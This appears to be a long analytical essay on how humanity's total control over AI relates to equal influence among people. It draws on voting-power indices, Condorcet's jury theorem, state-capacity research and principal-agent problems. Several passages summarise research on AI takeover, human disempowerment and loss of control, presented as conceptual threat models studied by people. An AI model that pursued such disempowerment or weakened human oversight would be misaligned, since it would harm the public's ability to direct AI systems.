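# Equal Influence among People and Humanity's Total Control over AI

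## What is meant by humanity's total control over AI and an equal share of it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now approve loans, write software and advise military commanders, and people disagree about who should decide what these systems do. Two common demands are that humans together keep control of what happens with AI and that each person have an equal share in that control.

Humanity's total control over AI and an equal share of that control are separate demands, and a world can meet either one without the other. If a small group commands every AI system, humans are in control, but most people have no part in it. If everyone on Earth has one vote on AI policy, but the result doesn't affect what AI systems do, people have equal shares of almost no control. We have to distinguish the two demands before we can ask whether equality weakens humanity's joint control or protects it.

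### The total and its division

Total human control is the extent to which people's decisions, taken together, determine what happens with AI. The distribution of influence is how much of that control each person has. Under a rule of equal say, every person's view has the same weight in a decision.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) uses "disenfranchisement" for a state in which humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation. The term concerns humanity's total influence, not how it is shared, so it doesn't matter whether people would have exercised that influence through democratic consultation or a single dictator would have done so on a whim. People ruled by a human tyrant who firmly controls the AI systems are therefore not disenfranchised in Bales's sense, however bad their lives may be. He distinguishes disenfranchisement from domination,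 in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, and from incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to feed themselves, form friendships and build good lives.

The Argentine jurist Carlos Rosenkrantz drew a similar distinction in democratic theory. In *Equality in Politics* (2004), he interprets the claim that democracy gives power to the people as a whole as a claim about their right to rule themselves collectively. He thinks how much power each citizen has relative to others is a separate question.

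With two quantities, each high or low, equal or unequal, there are four combinations.

| | Equal shares | Unequal shares |
|---|---|---|
| **High total control** | People decide together what happens with AI, and everyone's view weighs the same | A few people direct AI effectively and everyone else lives with their choices |
| **Low total control** | Everyone has the same say, and using it changes little | A few people hold most of the little influence that humans still have |

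Writers on AI use the term "power concentration" for high control that is shared very unequally, where a small group of people gains control that others cannot check. Low control is harder to picture because it can arise without anyone acting maliciously. The blog post *human empowerment in an ai society* gives the example of nations stuck in an endless arms race that none of them wanted. The leaders of the strongest states in such a race have far more influence than a farmer does, but they still cannot escape it.

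The four cells don't describe how well people live. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that some worlds with little human control could look like a utopia, where people are happy and benevolent AI systems manage society expertly. Someone who objects to that world is objecting to who makes the decisions, and has to explain why that matters when the decisions are good.

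### What it takes to be in control

Much writing on "loss of control" never defines control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then achieve them reliably. This definition excludes goals that would come about anyway, so humanity does not control the sunrise. It also excludes luck, so a person who wins the lottery without cheating did not control the outcome.

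By their account, anyone in control, whether a person, a company or a species, needs four things. They must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which cybernetics calls "requisite variety". And the people and machines they rely on must pursue goals that fit with their own.

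Humanity can meet this definition, though it fits awkwardly because it has no central authority and no agreed list of objectives. Its goals come from billions of people arguing, trading and copying one another. Chin and colleagues give the example of the ozone layer. People detected that it was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and carried out the ban, and the layer has been slowly recovering.

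The definition focuses on what people want rather than on the machines. A shepherd with a sheepdog controls the flock without commanding each sheep. Similarly, people could let AI systems do a good deal unsupervised and still control what they care about. People could also lose control without any AI system gaining it, for example if fake evidence reached the courts faster than judges could check it. Setting goals is part of control, too. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment with roughly 5,000 users of the social network X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative. The change persisted after they returned to the chronological feed. If software shapes what people want, they may get what they want and still have less control than they feel they have.

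Control is also only sometimes zero-sum. A government can strengthen its control at the people's expense, for instance by restricting speech, and AI may make that easier. But many parties can lose control at once without anyone gaining it. In 2025, three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so a failure at one of them could stop many firms at the same time. One therefore cannot calculate humanity's control by subtracting whatever control AI systems have, and taking influence from a few powerful people does not by itself give it to everyone else.

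### How the total could shrink without a coup

The best-known account of a decline in humanity's total control is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that large institutions have served people even as well as they have partly because people control them explicitly, through votes and consumer choices, and partly because the institutions have depended on people. Economies and states could not function without people's participation, so those in charge had a reason to attend to what people needed.

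According to this argument, rulers have had to offer their subjects something in return for their work, their taxes and at least their grudging consent. If AI does the work and its owners pay the taxes, rulers can ignore the population with little consequence to themselves. Elections can continue and votes can stay equal, but each vote has less influence. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one area lead to losses in another, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and culture shapes economic and political behaviour. They think the result could be effectively irreversible.

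*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) supports the dependence argument with a comparison to rentier states, countries whose governments live on oil income rather than on their citizens' labour. It argues that such governments have little incentive to look after their people, and that a government living on taxes from AI would be in the same position. The comparison is useful, but the paper overstates it. It says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for the two Gulf monarchies, where oil money pays for public jobs and services. The Gulf cases do illustrate that a population can be fairly comfortable and have very little say. Norway doesn't fit the argument well in any form, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Dependence on their people seems to be one reason governments serve them,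 and probably not the only one.

The argument also depends on AI continuing to replace people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this family of scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while it still needed a great deal of human labour, workers would keep much of their leverage.

Handing tasks to machines is not yet disempowerment. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call disempowerment permanent only if humanity loses both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of regaining it. People who can still replace the systems and revise the arrangement are not permanently disempowered. Like Bales, Sienicki and Sienicki hold that people could lose their influence and remain alive and prosperous.

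*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies a smaller-scale problem with a similar name, "situational disempowerment", in which someone using an AI chatbot comes away with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not really their own. This can happen to one person in an afternoon, but it matters for humanity's total control if it becomes common in important work, because teams of people and AI systems could then outcompete unaided people while drifting from what people value.

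### Equal votes and equal influence

"An equal share" is ambiguous too. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), distinguished impact from influence. A person's impact is the difference they make on their own, by voting one way rather than another. Their influence also includes the difference they make by persuading others. One person, one vote gives everyone equal impact, and an equal say, as defined above, guarantees no more than that. Influence can still be unequal, because a rich man may own a newspaper while a poor man cannot afford a copy, and a censor may silence one side without taking away its votes.

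Dworkin also distinguished horizontal comparisons, among private citizens, from vertical ones, between private citizens and officials. Horizontal equality alone is easy to achieve; he observed that even a totalitarian dictatorship has it, because none of its private citizens has any political power. Vertical equality of impact is impossible wherever voters elect representatives, because only the representatives vote on laws. Vertical equality of influence is at least conceivable. If legislators always voted as most of their constituents wished, a senator's own preference for a tax cut would make the cut no more likely than any other constituent's preference would.

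With AI, the vertical comparison is between an ordinary person and the people who run a leading AI company or the agency that regulates it. Hundreds of millions of users may have exactly as much influence as each other, yet far less than those who run the company or agency. Anyone who calls an arrangement "equal" should therefore specify which people it makes equal.

Dworkin did not think equal influence was a good ideal. He argued that a Rockefeller's political influence is wrong because it comes from an unjust fortune. If wealth were fairly distributed and some people still had more influence because they had studied harder or earned more trust, he saw nothing to correct. Citizens who held back their arguments to avoid persuading too many others would, he thought, be performing "a pointless minuet of deference". This is a strong reason not to demand equal influence in everything. But it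 is much less reassuring about a company founder who built the best AI system by fair means and now sways policy more than most parliaments do, because Dworkin's objection to Rockefeller would not apply to influence that was fairly gained.

### A say over AI and access to AI

Access to AI, meaning the ability to use or run an AI system oneself, is different from a say in how AI is governed, and a person can have either without the other. Companies often say they are "democratising AI" when they mean that more people can use it.

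*Democratising AI* (2023), by Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, found that people use "democratising AI" to mean wider use of AI systems, wider participation in building them, wider sharing of the profits, or wider influence over decisions about all of these, which is governance. The paper treats the first three as forms of access and only governance as a say. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, combined several of these meanings when he wrote of sharing the benefits, access and governance of advanced AI widely and fairly.

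The difference between access and control matters in practice because a public with a say may vote for less access. A drug-discovery system, for example, helps a fairly small circle of pharmaceutical researchers, but others can easily repurpose it to find new toxins. If the people at risk decide to restrict it, they exercise more control and have less access. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance comes first, since wide access is good only where the people it affects would choose it. That seems right up to a point, but a say that people never get to exercise doesn't make up for losing a tool they could have used.

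Some researchers are trying to build people's say over AI into the technology itself. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes making collective decision-making part of how AI systems are developed and deployed, as a technical counterpart to regulation. It draws on social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's conflicting preferences into one decision.

### Two worlds of 8 billion people

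Increasing humanity's total control over AI can conflict with sharing it equally, as a calculation with invented figures shows. In this calculation, total control ranges from 0, where nothing that happens with AI depends on human decisions, to 1, where all of it does.

In world A, humans have 0.8 of full control. A thousand people hold 90% of that, or 0.72, so each of them has 7.2 × 10⁻⁴. The rest of the 8 billion people share the remaining 0.08, so an ordinary person has about 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹. In world B, humans have only 0.1 of full control, but they share it equally, so each person has 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹.

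Humanity controls eight times as much in A as in B, yet the ordinary person in A has a fifth less. If humans have a total of *T* and a tiny group holds a fraction *c* of it, ordinary people have *T*(1 − *c*) between them. They do better than in an equal world only if that figure is larger than the equal world's total. In A the figure is 0.8 × (1 − 0.9), so the ordinary person does better there only if B's total is below about 0.08. The result depends heavily on *c*. If the thousand had held half of A's control instead of nine-tenths, the threshold would have been 0.4, and the ordinary person would have had much more in A than in B.

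No instrument can measure a value such as 0.8 for control. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap between AI's capabilities and society's capacity to control them as a simple subtraction, but they warn that neither quantity has an agreed scale. AI systems do not necessarily hold the 0.9 that humans lack in B, because control can be lost without passing to anyone. Both personal shares are so small that no one could feel the difference between them, which raises the separate question of whether either gives a person enough of a say.

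The deeper simplification is to treat influence as something that can be divided into portions. A majority can hold jointly what none of its members holds alone. Dworkin compared this to an orchestra, an idea he took from John Rawls. The players perform a symphony together that none of them could perform alone, and it would be odd to ask what fraction of the music belongs to each player. Under majority rule in world B, any 4,000,000,001 people who agree can direct all of the 0.1, although their shares add up to barely more than half of it. World A could be worse than the size of its shares suggests. If influence there works like weighted votes, which theorists of voting power have ways to measure, the thousand win whenever they agree, and the other 8 billion people matter only when the thousand split almost evenly.

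## Does giving everyone an equal say weaken a group's power to act?

Giving members of a group vetoes makes it harder for the group to act, but giving them equal votes doesn't by itself. People easily confuse the two because some organisations, such as NATO, treat members as equals by letting any one of them block a decision. Voting-power theory, the study of how much difference a vote can make under a given rule, offers a way to separate the effects of equal votes from those of vetoes.

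### Measuring the power to act

In 1954 the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik treated a vote as a contest for a fixed prize and measured each voter's expected share of it. Those shares always add up to one, so each member of a five-person committee gets one-fifth whether the committee decides by majority or by unanimity. Felsenthal and Machover (2004) object in *Voting Power Measurement* that a member who needs everyone's agreement to get anything done surely has less power than one who needs only a majority's, or at least a different amount.

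The American sociologist James Coleman argued that most votes settle whether a group will do something, such as pass a law, rather than who gets a prize, and that the consequences do not depend on who was on the winning side. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, therefore asked how easily a group's rules let it act, and what each member can do to start or stop an action. The paper is best known in its 1971 version.

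His measures start from a list of every way in which the members could divide into yes and no. With *n* members there are 2ⁿ such divisions. If *w* of them pass the proposal, the group's power to act is

*A* = *w* / 2ⁿ

Next, take one member and count the passing divisions in which that member is critical, meaning that the proposal would fail if he or she switched to no. Call that number *h*. Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices*, gives Coleman's two measures for individuals as

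power to prevent action = *h* / *w*

power to initiate action = *h* / (2ⁿ − *w*)

A member's power to prevent action is the share of passing divisions that would have failed if the member had voted no. A member's power to initiate action is the share of failing divisions that would have passed if the member had voted yes.

Penrose-Banzhaf voting power combines the two. It is a member's chance of being decisive, meaning that everyone else's votes leave the result up to that member, and it equals *h* / 2ⁿ⁻¹. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose published the idea in 1946, when many people hoped that the new United Nations would grow into a world government. The American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in the 1960s while studying whether weighted votes in legislatures could give citizens an equal say. Penrose also worked out that a member with voting power *v* gets the result they voted for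 with probability (1 + *v*) / 2, so even a member with no voting power gets it half the time, by luck.

### Five voters

Five people voting yes or no on a proposal can divide in 32 ways. Under simple majority, the proposal passes in 16 of them: ten in which three people say yes, five in which four do, and one in which all five do. Each member is decisive when exactly two of the other four say yes, which happens in 6 of the 16 ways those four can vote. Each member therefore has a voting power of 0.375, and the five together have 1.875.

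If one of the five is a dictator, the group's power to act is also 16/32, because the dictator says yes in half of the divisions. The dictator's voting power is 1 and everyone else's is 0. If the vote must be unanimous, a proposal passes in only one of the 32 divisions, so the group's power to act is 1/32. Each member is decisive only when the other four all say yes, so each has a voting power of 0.0625, and the sum is 0.3125.

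The same arithmetic works for other rules.

| Rule for five people | Equal say? | Power to act | Voting power of each member | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one member can act | Yes | 31/32 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |
| Simple majority | Yes | 16/32 | 0.375 | 1.875 |
| Four of five must agree | Yes | 6/32 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Unanimity | Yes | 1/32 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |
| One member has three votes, the rest have one; majority of votes | No | 16/32 | 0.875 for one, 0.125 for the rest | 1.375 |
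| Simple majority, but one member has a veto | No | 11/32 | 0.6875 for one, 0.1875 for the rest | 1.4375 |
| Dictator | No | 16/32 | 1 for one, 0 for the rest | 1 |

Equal rules appear at both the top and the bottom of the range for power to act, so equality can't determine it. Weights don't determine it either. Under a majority rule without ties, half of all divisions pass, however many votes each person has, because if everyone switched their vote, a division that passed would fail and one that failed would pass. When one person has a veto, a division and its reverse can both fail. In the five-person group, a single veto lowers the power to act from 16/32 to 11/32.

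Unequal weights change how much control the members have over the result between them. This is the sum of each member's chance of being critical, meaning that changing their vote would change the result. The sum can exceed 1 because several people can be critical to the same decision, and it is highest under simple majority. By Penrose's formula, the average member of a group of five gets the result they voted for about 69% of the time under simple majority, 60% under a dictator (counting the dictator, who always does) and 53% under unanimity. On this measure, moving from a dictator to an equal majority vote gives the members more control without reducing the group's power to act.

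In the top row of the table, where any one member can act alone, the group has an enormous power to act and its members have very little power over each other. Coleman's examples were false fire alarms and water pollution. Each farmer beside a stream can decide to pollute it, but stopping the pollution usually takes a majority. A world in which any company may release a dangerous AI system has the same structure. Dangerous systems can be released very easily in such a world, and nobody would say that humanity is in control. A high power to act is good only if the group should be able to take that action easily, which is why some proposals use separate rules for stopping and for proceeding.

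People with equal votes can still end up with unequal power. If three of the five agree to settle every question among themselves and then vote together, each of the three raises their voting power from 0.375 to 0.5. The other two fall to 0, and the sum drops from 1.875 to 1.5. In *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gelman shows that voters generally face this temptation. Cooperating within a bloc is selfish here because it helps the members but lowers average voting power across the electorate. The group's power to act stays at 16/32 if the bloc decides by majority. If the three vote yes only when all of them agree, the group's power to act falls to 4/32, because each of them then has a veto that isn't in the group's constitution.

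### Vetoes in the United Nations and the IMF

Vetoes can greatly reduce a group's power to act, as they do in the United Nations Security Council. The council began with 11 members, and an important decision needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. If an abstention counts as a no, 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes pass a decision, so the council's power to act was 0.028. The council now has 15 members and needs nine votes, again including the permanent five, and its power to act is 0.026. Coleman concluded that the original rules had nearly immobilised the council and that enlarging it made matters worse. The vetoes are the main reason the figure is so low, since requiring any nine votes out of 15 would give 0.30.

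A veto can even weaken the member that holds it. The most important decisions of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) need 85% of the votes, and the United States holds more than 15%, so it can block any of them alone. Leech calculates that this threshold gives the United States total power to prevent action but leaves every member, including the United States, with almost no power to initiate it. In 1943, when the Americans were proposing a four-fifths rule and expected to hold a third of the votes, John Maynard Keynes warned that the rule would limit their ability to get changes they wanted as much as it would help them stop changes they disliked.

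The Americans insisted on the veto anyway because they didn't trust the new institution. A country that fears bad decisions more than inaction may sensibly give up some of its power to initiate action so that it can block decisions it opposes. That choice looks worse when inaction is dangerous, as it would be if AI systems kept spreading while governments failed to agree on limits.

### What the figures leave out

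All of these numbers are calculated as if each person voted independently, choosing yes or no by tossing a fair coin. Leech defends this as a description of people's rights under a rule, since anyone may vote either way, rather than of their behaviour. Coleman likewise said that his analysis could help predict behaviour but couldn't do so by itself. The Security Council adopts dozens of resolutions in a typical year, despite its tiny calculated power to act, because its members negotiate before they vote.

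The coin-toss assumption is more misleading in large groups. Under it, each person in a worldwide majority vote of 8 billion people would have about a 1 in 112,000 chance of being decisive. This is far higher than 1 in 8 billion because the voters' chances of being decisive don't have to add up to one. But if each voter were even slightly more likely to say yes than no, such as 51% to 49%, the chance would be practically zero. Even a 1 in 112,000 chance barely improves anyone's odds of getting their way, so majority rule's advantage over a dictator, which is clear among five people, almost disappears.

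Majority rule has an advantage over a dictator when people's opinions have something in common, as they do in practice. Suppose 70% of people want stricter limits on AI. Majority rule gives that 70% what they want. A dictator drawn at random from the population would side with the majority 70% of the time and the minority 30% of the time, satisfying 58% of people on average. Real dictators aren't chosen at random, and one who owned the AI companies might satisfy far fewer.

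The measures don't account for speed. A dictator and a majority both have a power to act of 16/32, but the dictator can answer in a minute, while a referendum takes months. That delay is a real disadvantage of giving many people a vote on an urgent question, and vetoes don't cause it. The measures also leave out what voters know. Coleman measured whether a proposal passes, but total human control also depends on whether anyone carries out the decision. A majority might vote to switch off a data centre, but the owner could then go to court or move the model abroad, and a large group may be poor at checking what its officials do in the meantime.

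### An equal say without majority rule

Majority rule does very well in the table, but the philosopher Ben Saunders argues in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* (2010) that treating people as equals does not require it. He defines democracy as a group's decisions responding to its members' expressed wishes, political equality as each member having an equal chance of influencing those decisions, and majority rule as the most popular option winning. He argues that lottery voting meets the first two definitions without the third. Everyone casts a vote, and an official draws one ballot at random to decide the outcome.

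Lottery voting gives everyone an equal chance of deciding. It also responds to what people want, because an option with 60% of the votes has a 60% chance of winning, but this means the less popular option can win. Saunders uses lottery voting mainly to show that majority rule needs a justification of its own, though he thinks it has some merit where there is a permanent minority. If the same 40% of a country loses every vote, its members have equal votes but almost no influence. With a lottery, they would win about two decisions in five.

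In the five-person group, lottery voting has a power to act of 1/2 if we average over all divisions. Each person has a one-fifth chance of being decisive, and these chances sum to 1, the same as under a dictator. In effect, the group picks a dictator at random for each decision, with everyone equally likely to be chosen. Lottery voting is therefore a poor choice for irreversible decisions. If 1% of voters wanted to release an AI system that the other 99% considered catastrophic, they would have a 1% chance of winning each vote and a 63% chance of winning at least once in 100 votes. Under majority rule, they would lose every time, as long as the 99% kept their view.

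### Do equal votes produce good decisions?

A group that can act easily may still make bad decisions. The best-known argument that large groups of equals decide well is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters err independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

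If each voter is right 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing, a majority vote among three is right 57% of the time, among 101 about 84%, and among 1,001 more than 99.9%. Accuracy rises because individual errors largely cancel out. A majority vote among about 160 such voters is as accurate as one expert who is right 90% of the time.

The result reverses if voters are worse than chance. When each is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. Voters could plausibly be worse than chance on technical questions where the intuitive answer is wrong, or where someone has spent money to mislead them.

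Shared errors are a more common problem. In the extreme case, all 101 voters copy one source that is right 55% of the time, so the majority is also right 55% of the time. More realistically, suppose that widely shared evidence is misleading on one question in five, and that each voter's accuracy is 30% on those questions and 61.25% on the rest. Average accuracy is still 55%, but the majority gets nearly all the misleading questions wrong. As a result, 101 voters are right about 79% of the time, and adding more voters cannot raise that above 80%. If most people asked the same few AI systems for advice before voting on AI policy, a mistake in those systems would be a shared error, and it could well concern the companies that built them.

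The theorem doesn't show that equal votes are best, either. When some voters are better informed, the group is most accurate if each person's votes are proportional to the logarithm of their odds of being right. Someone who is right 80% of the time should have about seven times the weight of someone who is right 55% of the time. In a group of 100 ordinary voters and one such expert, giving the expert seven votes instead of one raises the group's accuracy from about 86% to 89%. That gain is worth having if everyone can tell who the expert is, but it is small compared with the risk if they can't, or if the person with seven votes has a stake in the answer.

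Condorcet's theorem applies to questions of fact, such as whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. Many disputes about AI are not of this kind, including how much economic growth a country should give up to reduce that danger.

### Are states that share power weaker?

States provide evidence on whether a group's decisions take effect, which the voting measures don't capture. Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguishes two senses in which a state can be powerful. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. The Roman and Chinese emperors had almost unlimited despotic power, but they had difficulty reaching people who were out of their sight. A modern democracy can't execute a critic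 just because the president wants it to, but it taxes wages before workers receive them, which no state could do before about 1850.

Mann sorts states by how much they have of each kind of power. Feudal states had little of either, and ancient empires had despotic power without much reach. Modern democracies have reach without despotic power, and Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came close to having both. He adds that the two dictatorships probably gave up some reach in exchange for their despotic power, since neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. The comparison is suggestive, but Mann makes it in passing and gives no figures, and Britain was not ahead on some measures of mobilisation, such as the share of national income spent on the war. His distinction doesn't depend on this comparison. Sharing power limits what rulers can do on their own, but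 whether it also limits what the state can do is a separate, empirical question.

Researchers have tried to answer this question by comparing many countries. Vaccaro (2023), in *Digging deeper into the state–democracy nexus*, reviews these studies and finds them inconclusive, partly because researchers use the terms "democracy" and "state capacity" for different measures. Individual countries show no consistent pattern either. Denmark and Sweden had effective administrations before they became democracies, whereas the United States built its central state afterwards. Greece was among the first European countries to let all men vote and still has fairly ineffective institutions. China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have capable states and aren't democracies.

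*Democracy and State Capacity. Exploring a J-shaped Relationship* (Bäck and Hadenius, 2008) finds that more democracy goes with weaker administration in strongly authoritarian countries, makes no difference in the middle of the range, and goes with much stronger administration in the most democratic countries. The paper's explanation is that a dictator can sometimes control officials from above, and citizens can control them from below if they have working elections, newspapers and the habit of voting. A country that has weakened its dictator but doesn't yet have all of these lacks both forms of control. *Awakening Leviathan* (Wang and Xu, 2018), which covers 1960 to 2009, finds that democratisation substantially increases state capacity in the long run.

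In his own, narrower study of more than 160 countries from 1945 to 2017, Vaccaro finds that where more people take part in civic organisations, officials later become more impartial. Experts contributing to the same database rated both participation and impartiality, so an expert's general impression of a country could make the link look stronger than it is. Some countries are exceptions. Jamaica has a lively civil society but an administration that runs on favours, and Singapore represses civic groups but has impartial officials.

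The Loop's *State-building prior to democratisation does not enhance economic development* finds little support in data from 1789 to 2019 for the common advice that countries should build a strong state first and share power later, at least for economic growth. Hanson (2015), in *Democracy and State Capacity*, finds that democracy and a capable state partly substitute for each other in getting children into school and keeping infants alive.

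Together, these studies give no good reason to think that sharing power generally weakens a state, and some reason to think that it strengthens well-established democracies. But they don't test an equal say on every decision, because citizens of these countries elect representatives, and a few thousand politicians and officials then make the decisions.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have a theory that would explain the mixed results. They describe a "narrow corridor" in which the state and society are each strong enough to hold the other in check. A despotic state that crushes society lies on one side of the corridor, and an absent state that can't keep order or protect anyone's rights lies on the other. Inside the corridor, the state and society develop together, as citizens resist the state's excesses and demand that it do more for them. On this view, sharing power strengthens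 a state when society is organised enough to use its share, but may not otherwise.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of decision-making. They think AGI could push countries out of the corridor on either side. Governments could use it to watch everyone and enforce every rule. If powerful AI spreads widely instead, private groups could hide their activities from the state or overwhelm it. Their example of near-perfect enforcement is a 2022 recall of Tesla's driving software, which the company had programmed to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as many human drivers do. Police rarely penalize a person for this, but a regulator could see that the software did it everywhere and stop it.

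In Mann's terms, such a government would gain infrastructural power without winning anyone's cooperation, so the historical record offers only limited reassurance. The dependence on citizens that Kulveit and colleagues describe may also explain why states that shared power were often more capable. A government that no longer depended on its people might lose little capacity by refusing to bargain with them.

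## Do large groups of equals lose control to those who act for them?

Even a group that votes quickly and wisely needs people to carry out its decisions, and it controls those people only if somebody checks what they do. Economists call the group the principal and the people it relies on its agents. Checking on agents takes time and money, and in a large group of equals almost nobody personally gains enough from it to justify the effort.

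### Free-riding on oversight

Suppose ten million people jointly own an AI service, and a proper audit of its managers would cost $10,000 and save the owners $100 million. An owner who paid for the audit alone would come out ahead only if their share of the savings exceeded $10,000, which is 0.01% of the total. With equal shares, each owner would gain only $10, so nobody pays for the audit and it never happens, even though it would save the owners 10,000 times its price.

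In general, if oversight brings the group a benefit *B* and costs *C*, a member with a share *s* gains by paying for it when *sB* > *C*. With *n* equal members, *s* is 1/*n*, so a member gains by paying only if the group has fewer than *B*/*C* members, which is 10,000 here. Even in a smaller group, each member would rather someone else paid. In a group of 5,000, each would gain $20,000 from the audit, but if they can't coordinate and all reason in the same way, game theory predicts that no one will pay about half the time.

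The economist Mancur Olson developed this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) and noticed that unequal groups can do better. If one of the ten million had 1% of the savings, that member would gain $1 million from the audit and would gladly pay for it, and everyone else would benefit for free. This is a serious reason to think that equality can make a group lose some of its control, because even members with tiny shares are better off when somebody has a large one.

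The same reasoning applies to attention as to money. Under the generous coin-toss assumption, a voter in a worldwide majority vote has a 1 in 112,000 chance of being decisive. Suppose the voter values an hour of their time at $20. Even if an hour of study were certain to turn a mistaken vote into a correct one, it would be worthwhile only if the right result were worth more than about $2.2 million to them personally. Anthony Downs, another economist, concluded in 1957 that it is often rational for voters to stay ignorant.

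But the ten million could vote to tax themselves to pay for the audit. It would cost each of them a tenth of a cent, and all of them would have reason to support it. Governments pay for auditors and inspectors this way, so free-riding is more an argument against relying on volunteers than against equal votes. Free-riding would still be a problem, because someone has to notice if the auditor stops doing the job. A manager who pockets 1% of the $100 million gains $1 million and has a strong reason to befriend the auditor, while each owner loses ten cents and has little reason to object.

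People are also less selfish than the model assumes. A member who cares about the others' losses counts the whole $100 million loss, and some journalists, campaigners and voters behave as if they do. I expect some oversight, but less than the group needs.

### One executive or many hands

When something goes wrong, the group also has to know which agent to blame. Alexander Hamilton used this point in *Federalist* 70 (1788) to defend the single president in the proposed American constitution against people who wanted an executive council. He wrote that having several executives tends "to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". His example was New York, where the governor shared the power to appoint officials with a council. After some scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council, the council blamed the governor's nominations, and the public could not tell who was right.

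The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson would ask what each person did, knew and could have prevented. He rejected blaming only the person at the top, who may have known nothing about it, and blaming everyone, which would treat the official who objected like the one who pushed the policy through. His approach is fair, but it takes a lot of investigating, and free-riding means that little investigating gets done.

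Hamilton's argument concerns the number of agents, so it is not an objection to having many equal principals. Two hundred million voters with one vote each can dismiss one president. Hamilton wanted many members in the legislature, where he thought disagreement improved deliberation. His argument does count against letting equals run the executive together, and against deciding everything by referendum, since nobody can dismiss the voters.

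Responsibility can also be unclear when only a few people are in charge. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes how American AI companies called antitrust law the biggest obstacle to working together on safety. In late September 2026, their leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House that approved regular meetings on safety standards. The next morning, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, revealed that the agency was investigating several of the signatories. If the companies now fail to coordinate, they can blame the threat of prosecution, and the administration can say that the accord approved their meetings.

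Austin also cites polls in which 63% of Americans favour a pause in AI development and data centre construction, and 86% support independent safety standards even if these slow AI down. People give up nothing by answering a poll, so the figures don't show what they would sacrifice for a pause. But the figures suggest that a large majority can agree on what it wants and still be unable to make its agents do it.

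### Shareholders and their managers

Evidence from companies with many shareholders goes back nearly a century. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They classed 44% of them as under management control because no owner held enough shares to direct the managers. The largest shareholder of the telephone company AT&T held less than 1%. The psychologist Arnold Tannenbaum, whose own research reached more hopeful conclusions, quotes them in *Control in Organizations* (1962) as saying that in big companies, individual initiative "no longer exists" for the mass of workers and owners.

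Dispersed ownership does the most damage when oversight is expensive. A shareholder with just under 1% of the shares would have paid for the $10,000 audit, but replacing AT&T's managers would have required a campaign among more than half a million shareholders. If that campaign cost $10 million and was worth $100 million to all shareholders combined, only someone with more than 10% of the shares would gain by running it.

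Later research supports the idea that large shareholders watch managers more closely. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2001) found that chief executives earn more when their companies do well by luck, for instance because the oil price rises. Each additional large shareholder on the board reduced this pay for luck by 23% to 33%.

Large shareholders also use their control for private gain. Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales (2004) compared what buyers paid for controlling blocks of shares with the market price of ordinary shares in the same companies. In 393 sales across 39 countries, control was worth an average of 14% of the company's equity, and the country averages ranged from −4% to 65%. Buyers presumably pay that premium because control gives them benefits that other shareholders don't get, such as contracts for their other businesses.

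Stijn Claessens and colleagues (2002) separated the two effects in 1,301 East Asian companies. A company was worth more when its largest owner was entitled to a larger share of the profits, and less when that owner's share of the votes exceeded their share of the profits. An owner with 40% of the votes and 10% of the profits can divert a dollar from the company to themselves and lose only ten cents of it. Oversight therefore improves when the overseer has a large stake in the result, and worsens when their votes exceed that stake.

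Dispersed ownership doesn't reliably ruin companies either. Harold Demsetz and Kenneth Lehn (1985) found no link between concentrated ownership and profits in 511 large American firms. They thought investors take big stakes in companies whose managers need watching and smaller stakes elsewhere. Shareholders can also sell, and a falling share price attracts buyers who may replace the managers. Humanity can't sell its stake in how AI turns out, so the success of some widely held companies is weak evidence that 8 billion people could manage without closely overseeing those who act for them.

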